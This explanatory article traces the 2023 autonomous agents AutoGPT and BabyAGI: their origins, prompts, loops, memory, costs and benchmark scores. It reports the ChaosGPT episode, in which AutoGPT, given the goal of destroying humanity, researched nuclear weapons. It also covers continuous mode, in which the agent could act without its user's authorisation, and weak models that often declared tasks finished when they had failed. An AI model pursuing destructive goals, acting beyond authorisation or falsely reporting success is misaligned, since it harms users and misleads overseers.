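# AutoGPT and the 2023 autonomous agents: why a cheap idea had to wait for better models

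## What were AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and what did people expect of them?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that two people, working separately, released within days of each other in spring 2023. A user gives either program a goal in plain English, and the program repeatedly calls a language model to split the goal into smaller tasks and work through them without a person typing each instruction. The model was usually GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March 2023. Both programs were ordinary software that relied on a model someone else had trained, and they cost almost nothing to build.

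AutoGPT and BabyAGI drew enormous attention but rarely finished a real task. Programs with much the same design now carry out long pieces of software work using newer models. The idea was sound, but the models available at the time weren't good enough to make it work. The episode is therefore a useful case for studying where AI capability comes from. Some easily built techniques improve an existing model immediately, while others do very little until a better model arrives. In April 2023, it wasn't clear which kind AutoGPT was.

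### Some terms

A *language model* is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to answer questions, write code and draft plans. The *prompt* is the text given to the model. Models read and write text in *tokens*, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to a model charge by the token. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call. GPT-4 kept nothing from one call to the next, so a programmer who wanted it to use an earlier result had to include that result in the new prompt.

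A *scaffold* is the ordinary software around a model: the prompts, the tools it can use, the memory, and the code that reads its output. The *underlying model* is the trained model that the scaffold calls. An *agent loop* is a scaffold that repeatedly asks the model for the next action, carries it out and feeds back the result. Using a scaffold is a form of *elicitation*, which means getting more useful performance from a model that already exists. Elicitation also includes asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, and giving it a small amount of extra training (*fine-tuning*).

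Scaffolds are cheap to build because they don't change the model itself. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, using a great many chips for a long time. A scaffold requires only the programmer's time and a fee for each call to the model. In the early README, or introductory page, of Auto-GPT (then spelled with a hyphen), the developer asked for donations because a full day of development could cost as much as $20 in fees to OpenAI. At the cheapest GPT-4 rate of the time, 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read, the model could read about half a million words for $20.

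People had good reason to take cheap additions like this seriously. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, with scaffolding as one of five categories. They expressed each benefit as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Going by those figures, a loop around GPT-4 should have improved it a lot for little money. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and different techniques helped with different tasks, so an average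 over past successes can't predict how much a new scaffold will add.

### Two programs in one week

BabyAGI was created by Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the Seattle venture capital firm Untapped Capital who describes himself as more an investor than a programmer. Kahn (2023) described its origins in a *Fortune* article, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" that produced business ideas, plans and marketing copy, a fad called HustleGPT. He wondered whether he could get GPT-4 to run a company by itself, so he built a prototype and tweeted about it. A friend called it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Nakajima realised only afterwards that his program would be better at working through tasks in general than at being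 a founder.

He shared the prototype on 28 March 2023. The accompanying write-up, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, has the form of a research paper, but GPT-4 wrote it from the program's code. It describes a system that completes a task, generates new tasks from the result and reorders the list by priority. Its list of risks includes a fairly good forecast of the next two years: the system depends heavily on GPT-4's accuracy, and may struggle to finish anything if the model's answers or new tasks are wrong.

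A few days later Nakajima published a cut-down version of the code on GitHub. It had 140 lines, 105 of them code. In the README he explained where the name came from and added that he did not mean to imply "that this is AGI". As Kahn pointed out, this first version did not carry out its own answers. If a task was to contact ten customers, the program only produced text about contacting them. Other developers then made versions that could act on the internet.

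Toran Bruce Richards created AutoGPT. He was the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, a small company that applied techniques from video games to other software. The code repository dates from 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Richards released the program on 30 March. A tweet from that day, reproduced by the newsletter writer Gabor Soter, called AutoGPT an experiment to make GPT-4 "fully autonomous" and told readers they could now give the AI any task they liked.

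AutoGPT was a much bigger program than BabyAGI, at about 7,300 lines according to *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 essay in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. It could search the web, save files and store notes for later. By default it stopped after every action and waited for the user to approve the next one. Users could turn this off with a "continuous mode", but Richards advised against it in the README because the program might run forever or do things its user would never have authorised.

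To run either program, people had to install Python, type commands into a terminal and pay OpenAI for access. AgentGPT, from a team called Reworkd, removed most of that work by letting people set up an agent in a web browser. A Telegram (2023) channel that tracks popular code listed it among rising projects on 11 April.

In one offshoot, ChaosGPT, a user gave AutoGPT goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and let it run. Fox News had reported on it by 10 April. ChaosGPT reportedly did some research into nuclear weapons and posted a few tweets disparaging humankind, which fairly reflects how little AutoGPT could do with a large goal. When people tried something similar with BabyAGI, it apparently refused to turn the world into paperclips. According to Latent Space, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of AI wiping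 out humanity, noted the refusal with approval.

### How fast it spread

GitHub users can star a project with one click, to bookmark it or show approval. AutoGPT had 2,104 stars on 2 April, according to *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023), an issue of Changelog Nightly, a daily email about popular code. Later issues listed 15,804 stars on 7 April, 35,559 on 12 April and 50,278 on 13 April, with 11,969 of them added that day. LangChain, then the standard toolkit for building software on language models, had a total of 25,746 stars on 13 April.

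AutoGPT passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April, three weeks after its release, according to *Agents on the Brain*, published that spring by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. That was more than the programming language Go had, or Kubernetes, the software that runs a large share of the world's servers. BabyAGI had about 12,000. Stars only measure interest, though, and take almost no effort to give. Someone who starred AutoGPT after watching a video of it counts the same as someone who used it every day, and the first group was probably much larger.

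### What people said it would do

The boldest claim was in AutoGPT's own README. In early April 2023 Richards described Auto-GPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". By the middle of the month, the description said that it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Both versions of the README listed the same limitations, including a warning that the program might not do well in complex, real-world business situations, followed by "In fact, if it actually does, please share your results!" This suggests that Richards did not have a profitable business to show.

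An April essay in Latent Space called autonomous agents the next "killer app" of AI, after writing tools, image generators, coding assistants and chatbots. It acknowledged that neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI involved training a model or any other new machine learning. It argued that existing models, run in an endless loop with the right prompts, could now do long stretches of work towards a high-level goal. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who called such programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". But it compared the agents of 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015, and predicted that people would hand over control gradually during the following decade. It also noted that researchers had found GPT-4 weak at planning, and concluded that reliable agents would probably need better underlying models.

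In *Fortune* on 15 April, Kahn wrote that BabyAGI turned GPT-4 into a useful digital assistant that could plan and run a campaign to grow a Twitter following or operate a content marketing business. He thought free programs like it might threaten well-funded startups building commercial assistants, and named Adept, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection, which had raised $225 million. His evidence for what the programs could do was mostly videos people had tweeted of them prospecting for sales, researching products, or writing and testing code. A video of one successful run doesn't show how many runs went badly before it.

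The experts Kahn interviewed were warier. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called agents built on GPT "potentially much more powerful" than language models alone and said it was easy to imagine them becoming hard to control. He saw the most immediate danger as accidentally running up a bill from OpenAI. The investor Nathan Benaich saw an exciting opportunity, and said it would now matter hugely what the agents were suited for and how robust they were when the public tried them on every sort of task. The programs were two weeks old, so nobody in the article could answer either question.

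Sequoia Capital explained the appeal with the example of booking a restaurant. A language model can look up the best restaurants in a city. An ordinary agent can find a highly rated one with a free table and book it for two. An autonomous agent, the firm wrote, could find the best restaurant for its user's schedule and tastes, then book it for the user and a friend. But after trying agents on email digests and travel plans, the firm found it unclear how useful they were for real tasks, since they often struggled to carry out the subtasks they had set themselves. It left open whether autonomous agents would be a lasting shift or one more step among many. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* said that the general-purpose agents then available had only limited capacity for specific tasks beyond making lists.

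The doubts were public from the start, often in the same articles as the enthusiasm. But hardly anyone had a figure for how often an agent would finish a job. Optimists pointed to demonstrations and sceptics to their own frustrating experiences with the software, neither of which is much help in estimating a success rate.

### What became of the projects

In October 2023 Significant Gravitas announced that it had raised $12 million in venture funding to develop AutoGPT further. It went on to build a rather different product from the program that had made it famous. According to a mirror of the AutoGPT repository, the developers reorganised the code on 20 September 2024 for what they called a "stealth launch" of the AutoGPT Platform. The original agent is now in a folder named "classic". On the platform, users build workflows by connecting ready-made blocks, each of which does one defined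 job. A person can therefore fix the order of the steps in advance, which the 2023 program left to GPT-4.

The platform was still labelled a beta in early 2026, but it was under heavy development. The project had made the homemade agent loop famous, but in February 2026 AutoGPT (2026) connected its CoPilot assistant to the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit from the model developer Anthropic with a built-in agent loop. In March AutoGPT (2026) added a way to import workflows from n8n, Make.com and Zapier, three established automation services, which suggests it now competes with them. The release notes for May and June, AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026), describe an "always-on" assistant called AutoPilot that can run agents on a schedule. Paid subscriptions went live in the same weeks, according to AutoGPT's *What's New* (2026), and a bot for the chat service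 Discord followed in the summer.

Public interest in AutoGPT has mostly faded. It had 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026, making it the 40th most-starred project on GitHub, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026). But it gained only 826 stars in the 61 days to 27 November, according to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026). On 13 April 2023, it had gained about that many every two hours. Its developers merged 1,412 code changes over the same 61 days.

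BabyAGI never became a company. Nakajima kept his job as an investor, and in October 2024 he described his coding projects as an "incredibly fun hobby" in Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*. That September he had archived the original program and replaced it with a new one of the same name, an experimental framework for an agent that writes its own functions. In his introduction to the new BabyAGI, he wrote that trying to extend the first version had convinced him that anyone who wants a general autonomous agent should start with the simplest program that can extend its own code. In the README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, he warns that he has never held a job as a developer and that nobody should use the code in production. The code was last changed on 31 January 2026, according to What's Trending in AI's *BabyAGI*.

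## How did the agent loops work?

AutoGPT was mostly one long prompt. At every step, the program sent the model this prompt and the latest results, then carried out the command in the reply. The developers changed the code constantly in spring 2023, but users saved copies of roughly the April version on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and programs.

### AutoGPT's prompt

A user who started AutoGPT typed in a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. Anyone who left these blank got an agent called Entrepreneur-GPT, with the goals of increasing net worth, growing a Twitter account, and developing and managing multiple businesses. Tebbs (2023), in *AutoGPT's Prompt*, published the text that the program sent to the model. The default role described an AI designed to "autonomously develop and run businesses with the", but the rest of the sentence, "sole goal of increasing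 your net worth", was missing. In the set-up code on Hugging Face, the developers had split the sentence across two lines without the brackets needed to join them, so Python used only the first line. The model still had the list of goals, so the bug probably did little harm.

The instructions after the role were to make decisions "independently without seeking user assistance" and to pursue simple strategies with no legal complications. The rest of the prompt was nearly the same for every user. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, reproduced it in her June 2023 survey, *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*.

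The prompt continued with five constraints, starting with a "~4000 word limit for short term memory" and advice to save important information to files immediately. Short-term memory meant the recent messages that the program could fit into the next prompt. The figure was too high for the April code, since the default limit in the settings on Hugging Face was 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, for the prompt and reply combined.

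Another constraint was that "thinking about similar events will help you remember". This had a basis in the software, which searched its stored notes for text similar to the recent messages. If the model wrote about a similar event, the search was more likely to find the right note.

Weng's copy of the prompt then listed twenty commands. The model could search Google, browse a website, read and write files, copy a code repository, run a Python program, generate an image or send a tweet. It could start helper agents running on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, and send them messages. It could also do nothing, or declare the task complete and shut down. The code on Hugging Face added commands for controlling the user's computer directly, but only if the user had switched them on.

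A short list of resources followed, then four lines headed "Performance Evaluation" that told the model to review its actions continuously, criticise its own "big-picture behavior", reflect on past decisions, and finish in as few steps as possible because every command had a cost.

Finally, the prompt specified the form of the reply. It had to be in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that ordinary programs can read. Hugging Face has the template, which comes to this:

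```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": ...,
    "reasoning": ...,
    "plan": ...,
    "criticism": ...,
    "speak": ...
  },
  "command": { "name": ..., "args": { ... } }
}
```

### One cycle

The main loop, as preserved on Hugging Face, is under 200 lines long, and much of that is code for talking to the user. In outline:

```
history = []
memory = []

repeat:
    related = up to 10 memories similar to the last 9 messages
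    prompt  = role + goals + rules + commands + date
              + related + recent history + "choose the next command"
    reply   = model(prompt)
    thoughts, command = parse_json(reply)

    show thoughts and command to the user
    if user refuses:          stop
    if user types a comment:  result = comment
    otherwise:                result = run(command)

    add reply and result to memory
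    add reply and result to history
```

Building the prompt was the most delicate part because everything had to fit within 4,000 tokens. In Hugging Face's *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, the program reserved 1,000 tokens for the reply, which left 3,000. The fixed instructions, the date and the retrieved memories could take up to 2,500 of those, and the program dropped memories one at a time until they fitted. It then added recent messages, starting with the newest, and stopped at the first one that was too long to fit. If the instructions, date and memories used all 2,500 tokens, only about 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, remained for recent messages and the closing instruction, which helps explain why these agents forgot things.

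The closing instruction was "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above". The developers explained in a code comment that they put it last because the memories and earlier messages could "distract the AI" and make it forget that its job was to find the next task.

This version of AutoGPT made its main call to GPT-3.5 by default, although the program was known for using GPT-4. A comment in the loop marks this as something to fix. An early prototype had used GPT-4, and according to GitHub's *Auto-GPT v0.4.4* release notes, GPT-4 became the default for choosing commands "once again" after OpenAI made it generally available. Users could change the setting, and many who had access to GPT-4 presumably did. But some of the people who tried AutoGPT that spring and were disappointed with GPT-4 had probably been using GPT-3.5.

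The program then had to find the command in the model's reply. Models often got the JSON slightly wrong, with a missing bracket or some extra text, so ordinary software couldn't read it. AutoGPT therefore passed every reply through a function called `fix_json_using_multiple_techniques`. Weng noted that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing formats. Rodrigo, a developer who built his own version, found that when GPT-3.5 returned badly formed JSON, asking again often worked.

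By default, the user then had to approve each command the model proposed, even though the model had instructions never to seek the user's help. The user could type "y" to accept the command, "y -5" to accept the next five, or "n" to quit. AutoGPT treated any other input as feedback and sent it to the model in place of a result.

If the user approved, the program ran the command and turned the result into text. It also turned errors into text, so the model could at least try something else. It then added the model's reply and the result to the history and the long-term memory, and started the cycle again.

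### A recorded turn

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), an article for the company Jina AI, shows one step by an AutoGPT agent named VueGPT. The agent's job was to build websites with Vue, a popular toolkit for web pages, and its immediate goal was to build a to-do list application.

| Field | What VueGPT produced | Purpose of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | Check for updates to Vue, install any, then start on the application | State the general idea for the next move |
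| Reasoning | The latest stable version has new features, bug fixes and support | Justify the idea before committing to a command |
| Plan | Check for updates; update if necessary; otherwise build the application | Keep a longer list of steps in view |
| Criticism | "None" | Catch mistakes in the plan |
| Command | Search Google for "VueJS latest version update" | Tell the software what to do |

The software acted only on the command. It displayed the other fields to the user and saved them as text, but never checked whether the agent was following its plan. The plan could influence the next step only if the model read it again in the history. The model also had to fill in the criticism field, but the software accepted "None" as an answer.

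doutv, in *Explain Auto GPT*, recorded a turn in which the model used every field. The goal was to search for news about GPT-4. The agent had just received its search results and proposed saving them to a file, on the grounds that an AI with a short-term memory should save important information. That is the first constraint in the prompt, repeated almost word for word. The plan suggested adding the date and time to the file name. Under criticism, the model noted that it should avoid cluttering the user's files. Then it chose the name `gpt4_news.txt`, without a date or time. The written thoughts clearly had something to do with the command, but the model didn't follow all of its own advice even within a single reply.

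### Vector memory

AutoGPT's long-term memory worked by similarity. After each step the program sent the new text to a separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, which converts text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Grootendorst explains this step in an illustrated guide to the program. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. To measure how alike two passages are, a program can multiply the matching numbers in their lists and add up the results:

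similarity(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

AutoGPT made an embedding of the last nine messages, compared it with the embedding of every stored memory, and retrieved the ten closest. It inserted the original text of those memories into the prompt after the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". Users could keep the memories in a local file or in a database designed for this kind of search, including Pinecone, Redis and Milvus, according to the newsletter sudoapps.

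The vector databases were unnecessary. Xiao pointed out that at a few dollars for about every ten steps, hardly anyone would accumulate more than a few thousand memories. A plain comparison against 10,000 memories takes less than a second, while a call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Dan Chen, who reviewed the code for Sequoia Capital in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, thought that saving everything to an ordinary JSON file would work just as well. Rodrigo set up a vector database for his version and never needed it.

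The retrieval itself may not have helped much either. Until an agent had stored more than ten memories, a search for the ten closest returned all of them, and many repeated messages already in the recent history. A memory system uses more tokens and may improve performance only in long runs, as AutoGPT's maintainers conceded on GitHub in September 2023, and few runs that year were both long and productive.

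### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI had a different centre. Where AutoGPT left the model to restate its plan in every reply, BabyAGI kept the plan as a list in ordinary software and used the model to update it. The user supplied an objective and a first task. In outline:

```
tasks = [first task]

repeat:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = related results from the vector store
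    result  = model("do this task", objective, context, task)
    save result in the vector store

    new   = model("create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks = model("put these in order", objective, tasks + new)
```

Each pass through the loop called the model three times, each time with a separate short prompt. The execution prompt contained the objective, some earlier results and the current task, as LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* shows for its own version. According to KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023), the task-creation function took the objective, the last task and its result, and the tasks still waiting, and returned a list of new tasks. The prioritisation function then reordered the whole list.

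Suppose the objective is to open a bakery and the first task is to list what a bakery needs. The execution call returns a list that includes premises, an oven and a food licence. The task-creation call turns these into three new tasks, and the prioritisation call might move the licence to the top because the others depend on it. On the next pass the model works on the licence task, which in the published version meant writing a paragraph about food licences rather than obtaining one.

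BabyAGI stored the results of finished tasks in Pinecone, a vector store, so that the model could draw on them in later ones. It kept the task list separately and passed it to the model in full. BabyAGI could therefore fail to retrieve an earlier result, but it was much less likely to omit a remaining task.

Before Nakajima cut BabyAGI down for release, it could search the web and add to files, as he explained in Arize's *What Is BabyAGI?*. The published program had neither tool, so it couldn't check anything against outside sources. If the model produced a false result, the program based its next tasks on that result.

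BabyAGI also had no equivalent of AutoGPT's approval step or its shutdown command. Its README on GitHub describes an infinite loop and includes a warning about leaving it running. The loop could in principle run out of tasks, but the program prompted the model for more after each one it finished.

### Where the design came from

AutoGPT runs what Chen calls a "modified ReAct loop". ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues had already published, alternates between reasoning and action. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, and receives an observation in return, repeating the sequence until it has an answer. According to Weng's summary, ReAct did better than the same setup without the thoughts, both on questions that required looking up facts and on decision tasks such as shopping in a simulated online store. In AutoGPT, the thoughts lead to a command, and the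 command returns a result.

Richards doesn't seem to have started from ReAct, though. An undated prototype on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, has much of the later prompt, including the goals and the criticism field, but its reply format puts the command before the thoughts. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after a command can't improve it. By April the thoughts came first, as they do in ReAct, an important change that was easy to make. Whoever made it may have read the paper or just noticed that the order mattered.

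The prototype shows how simple the first idea was. Its commands did nothing. If the model chose to search Google, the program returned only a sentence saying that it was executing a Google search. The prompt offered the model a command called `memory_add`, but the code recognised only `commit_memory`, so using `memory_add` produced an "unknown command" message. An earlier draft of the prompt, also on GitLink, opened with "CURRENT BALANCE: $100.00".

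The self-criticism only loosely resembles Reflexion, a method by Shinn and Labash. A Reflexion agent attempts a task and receives a signal for success or failure. The software also stops an attempt that runs too long or in which the agent repeats the same action and gets the same observation. The model then writes a reflection on what went wrong, guided by two examples of failed attempts with good reflections, and the program adds up to three of these reflections to the agent's memory. AutoGPT's model had to criticise a plan before it knew how the plan would turn out. The April loop gave it no score, and no code checked for repeated actions, an omission that soon became obvious.

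Reflexion appeared in March 2023, the same month as AutoGPT, so Richards may have come up with the criticism field independently. Chen describes a separate call in which the model reviews a proposed action and labels it good or bad. That is closer to real scrutiny, but the April loop on Hugging Face doesn't have it, so it was probably added later.

BabyAGI's contribution was to keep adding to its task list and reordering it as results came in. Its later README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, is a bit generous in crediting the original with having "introduced task planning as a method for developing autonomous agents". Researchers were already prompting models to split problems into smaller ones, and HuggingGPT, a research system from the same month, used ChatGPT to turn a request into a list of tasks that recorded which ones depended on others.

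The hobby projects mainly broadened what agents could attempt. ReAct agents worked with a small, fixed set of actions on problems that had a definite answer. AutoGPT accepted any goal a user typed, ran on the user's own computer, and could write and run programs, which in principle let it do almost anything a computer can do. It also combined search, files, memory and helper agents in one package that anyone with some patience could install. These additions gave the model many more possible next steps, including far more bad ones, but did not make it better at choosing among them.

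### What a run cost

Xiao worked out the price of an AutoGPT task from OpenAI's rates for the version of GPT-4 with a context window of 8,000 tokens. He assumed that every step filled the window, with 80% going to the prompt and 20% to the reply:

- prompt: 6,400 tokens × $0.03 per 1,000 = $0.192
- reply: 1,600 tokens × $0.06 per 1,000 = $0.096
- total: $0.288 per step

He estimated that the average small task takes 50 steps, which would cost $14.40. At ten seconds per call, the task would take more than eight minutes.

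Two-thirds of that money pays for the model to read the prompt. Because GPT-4 kept nothing between calls, the user paid for the same instructions and much of the same history again at every step. Without a limit on the context, each step would also have cost more than the last. If the fixed prompt has P tokens and each step adds k tokens of history, the prompts for N steps add up to roughly PN + kN²/2 tokens, so doubling the length of a long run nearly quadruples the cost. The limit capped the cost of each step by leaving some of the history out of the prompt.

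The $14.40 figure is best read as a high estimate. Early steps have little history to include, so their prompts are shorter. The replies were often short too. VueGPT's ran to a little over 100 words, or perhaps 250 tokens with the JSON, and a step with a reply that size would cost about $0.21 even with a full prompt. Under the April code's default limit of 4,000 tokens, a step would have cost at most $0.15 at GPT-4 prices, or $7.50 for 50 steps, and GPT-3.5 was cheaper still. Xiao also gave no data for his average of 50 steps.

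Even so, a few dollars was a lot for an errand that might fail. When an errand succeeded, AutoGPT couldn't save the steps that had worked and run them again with one word changed. In Xiao's example, a user who had paid $14.40 to find a Christmas recipe would have to pay another $14.40 to find one for Thanksgiving.

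## How did the 2023 agents score when they were tested?

Over the rest of 2023, researchers began to measure how often agents finished a job. They tested the agents on factual questions, simulated shopping and housework, and practical jobs on a real computer. Success rates were mostly low, but they depended heavily on which model the agent used and how much help the researchers had built into the agent.

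### AutoGPT on GAIA

The most direct test came in November 2023, when *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues) tested AutoGPT, with GPT-4 as its model, on a new set of 466 questions. Craig Swift, a co-author, was from AutoGPT, so the team is unlikely to have set the program up to fail.

GAIA questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. For one of the easiest, an assistant has to find how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote the question needed eight steps and eight minutes to reach the answer, 90. Every question has one short correct answer, so a computer can mark it. The question writers also had instructions to avoid answers that already appeared online in plain text, because a model might reproduce those from its training data.

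The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and about five steps, though the acne question shows how loose that limit is. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools.

The authors compared AutoGPT with GPT-4 on its own and GPT-4 with plugins, which were ChatGPT add-ons for jobs such as browsing, calculating and reading files. They chose the plugins by hand to suit each question. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, without tools. The human scores come from the people who checked the questions. The table's "All" column weights each level by its number of questions.

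| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All (466) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.7% | 6.8 |

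AutoGPT answered 21 questions correctly at Level 1 and one at Level 2, while GPT-4 alone averaged about 13 and six. With the loop, AutoGPT got about eight more easy questions right and about five fewer harder ones, for an overall lead of roughly two questions out of 466. That lead is too small to mean much, especially since AutoGPT's scores seem to come from a single run. GPT-4 Turbo did better overall than AutoGPT without looking anything up.

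AutoGPT was also slower than a person. It averaged 7.6 minutes a question at Level 1, or about 53 minutes of running for each correct answer. At Level 2 it averaged 11.7 minutes a question, or about 48 hours of running for its one correct answer. These figures are rough because only 20 questions were timed. GPT-4 alone replied in about 11 seconds.

Mialon and colleagues called AutoGPT's results disappointing. They suspected that its prompt or the settings it used to call GPT-4 might be partly to blame, and wanted someone to test it again. They described the score for GPT-4 with plugins as an estimate of what it might do if it had stable plugins and could select them itself. In their test, a person chose the plugins, which was one of the harder decisions, and nobody could repeat the test exactly because plugins changed or disappeared from week to week.

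The gap between 4.7% and 14.6% therefore doesn't measure exactly how much AutoGPT lost by working alone. But the same model, with decent tools and a little human help, answered about three times as many questions correctly. At least part of AutoGPT's shortfall was *scaffold-limited*, meaning that better software around the same model could have removed it. Even the plugin version got no Level 3 questions right, while people got 87% of them. Later agents scored far higher on GAIA.

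### The same loop with different models

In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He kept AutoGPT's design fixed and changed the model inside it (*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*). Their agent worked in two simulated environments instead of on the open internet.

One was WebShop, an imitation online shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent was told what to buy, such as a folding storage box in faux leather, 60 × 40 × 40 cm, and could search, click on items, go back or buy. A purchase counted as a success only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all matched the instruction. The test covered only the first 50 instructions to save money, mostly on GPT-4.

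The other was ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. To heat a mug and put it on the countertop, for example, the agent has to find the mug, pick it up, work out how to heat it and carry it to the countertop. The agent was tested on the standard 134 games, which take place in rooms kept out of the benchmark's training material.

For comparison they took small models that other researchers had trained on demonstrations of these same tasks. They also tried a combination, in which the small model suggested the next action and the language model decided whether to follow it. The success rates were:

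| Model in the AutoGPT loop | WebShop | WebShop with one suggestion | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (open model) | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Small trained model alone | 22.7% | | 30.6% | |

The ALFWorld results are the most informative in the study. GPT-4 won 65 of the 134 games and GPT-3.5 won ten, with the same prompt, tools and limit on steps. Only the model changed, so the model must explain the difference, and the loop can't have been the only thing holding the agent back. On these games the AutoGPT design was *model-limited*, because it gave little benefit until the model improved. Vicuna couldn't even start, because it couldn't write its replies in the required format. A gap this large would also have mattered to anyone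 who ran AutoGPT on GPT-3.5 that spring.

The weaker models were also bad at detecting when they had finished. GPT-3.5 apparently ended 87% of its ALFWorld games before running out of steps, but won only 7.5%. GPT-4 ended 58% and won 48.5%. When an agent works unsupervised, wrongly reporting a job as done is worse than giving up on it.

The small model's suggestions were a simple addition to the scaffold, and they barely helped on ALFWorld. With them, GPT-4 won four more games, which could easily be chance, and GPT-3.5 won six fewer. The small model often recommended the same action repeatedly, and Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often fell into the same repetition. GPT-4, the better model, got more out of the suggestions, rejecting 85% of them and sometimes picking out the useful part of a bad one.

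WebShop is a partial exception. The small model's suggestions were sensible there, and every language model improved with them. With five suggestions instead of one, GPT-3.5 scored 23%, about the same as GPT-4 without any. The better scaffold made up for the weaker model, but GPT-3.5 may have added little beyond following good suggestions, since the small model scored 22.7% by itself.

These numbers have wide margins of error. Each model had only one run without suggestions, and on WebShop the gap between GPT-4 and Claude is just five purchases. The trained models were also allowed more steps, 100 against 20 on WebShop and 50 against 35 on ALFWorld, which put the language models at a disadvantage. These problems are far too small to explain the difference between 65 games and ten.

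### A simpler loop that did better

Testing different models in the same loop can show that the model matters, but not whether the loop is any good. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides a comparison on ALFWorld, because it used the same 134 games to test its own method, which AutoGPT's loop resembles. Google's PaLM, an older model than GPT-4, won 57% of the games on average and 71% with the best set of prompts. With that best set, a version of GPT-3 won 78.4%. An older model in a simpler loop had done much better than GPT-4 in AutoGPT.

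The comparison is even starker with GPT-3.5. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) put the model in a loop like ReAct's, and it won 54% of the games on average. In the AutoGPT design, it won 7.5%. Changing the scaffold around GPT-3.5 raised the win rate about as much as replacing the model with GPT-4 did.

The main difference was probably in the examples. A ReAct prompt contained two complete solutions to games of the same type, including the thoughts, so a prompt for heating a mug showed two examples of heating something else. Yang and colleagues gave their models only one to three short examples of how to use the tools, and suspected that GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse because their prompts didn't include a whole game. A smaller difference was that the software in *AutoGen* carried out the valid action closest to whatever the model wrote, so a badly phrased command did no harm. Another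 was the limit of 35 steps, which was tight for a benchmark in which some games take even an expert program more than 50.

Much of AutoGPT's problem on ALFWorld was its scaffold, but a scaffold that relies on worked examples needs someone to write them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's benefits appear when the prompt writer can supply examples close to the particular problem, and warned that this may not be practical where there are many kinds of problem. ALFWorld has six kinds, so examples can be written for each, but AutoGPT's developers couldn't prepare two solved examples for every goal a user might type. A general-purpose agent needs a model that can work out for itself what weaker models had to be shown, as GPT-4 often could.

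ALFWorld scores from different papers are a poor way to rank models. In *ReSpAct* (2024), a ReAct loop, apparently running on GPT-4o, won 79.4% of the 134 games on average. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), a ReAct loop with the much newer GPT-5.4-mini won only 38.8% at the first attempt. It won 96% of the games that involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere, and none of those that involved cleaning one. A general lack of ability wouldn't produce such a lopsided result, so something was probably missing from the set-up. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the set-up stays the same.

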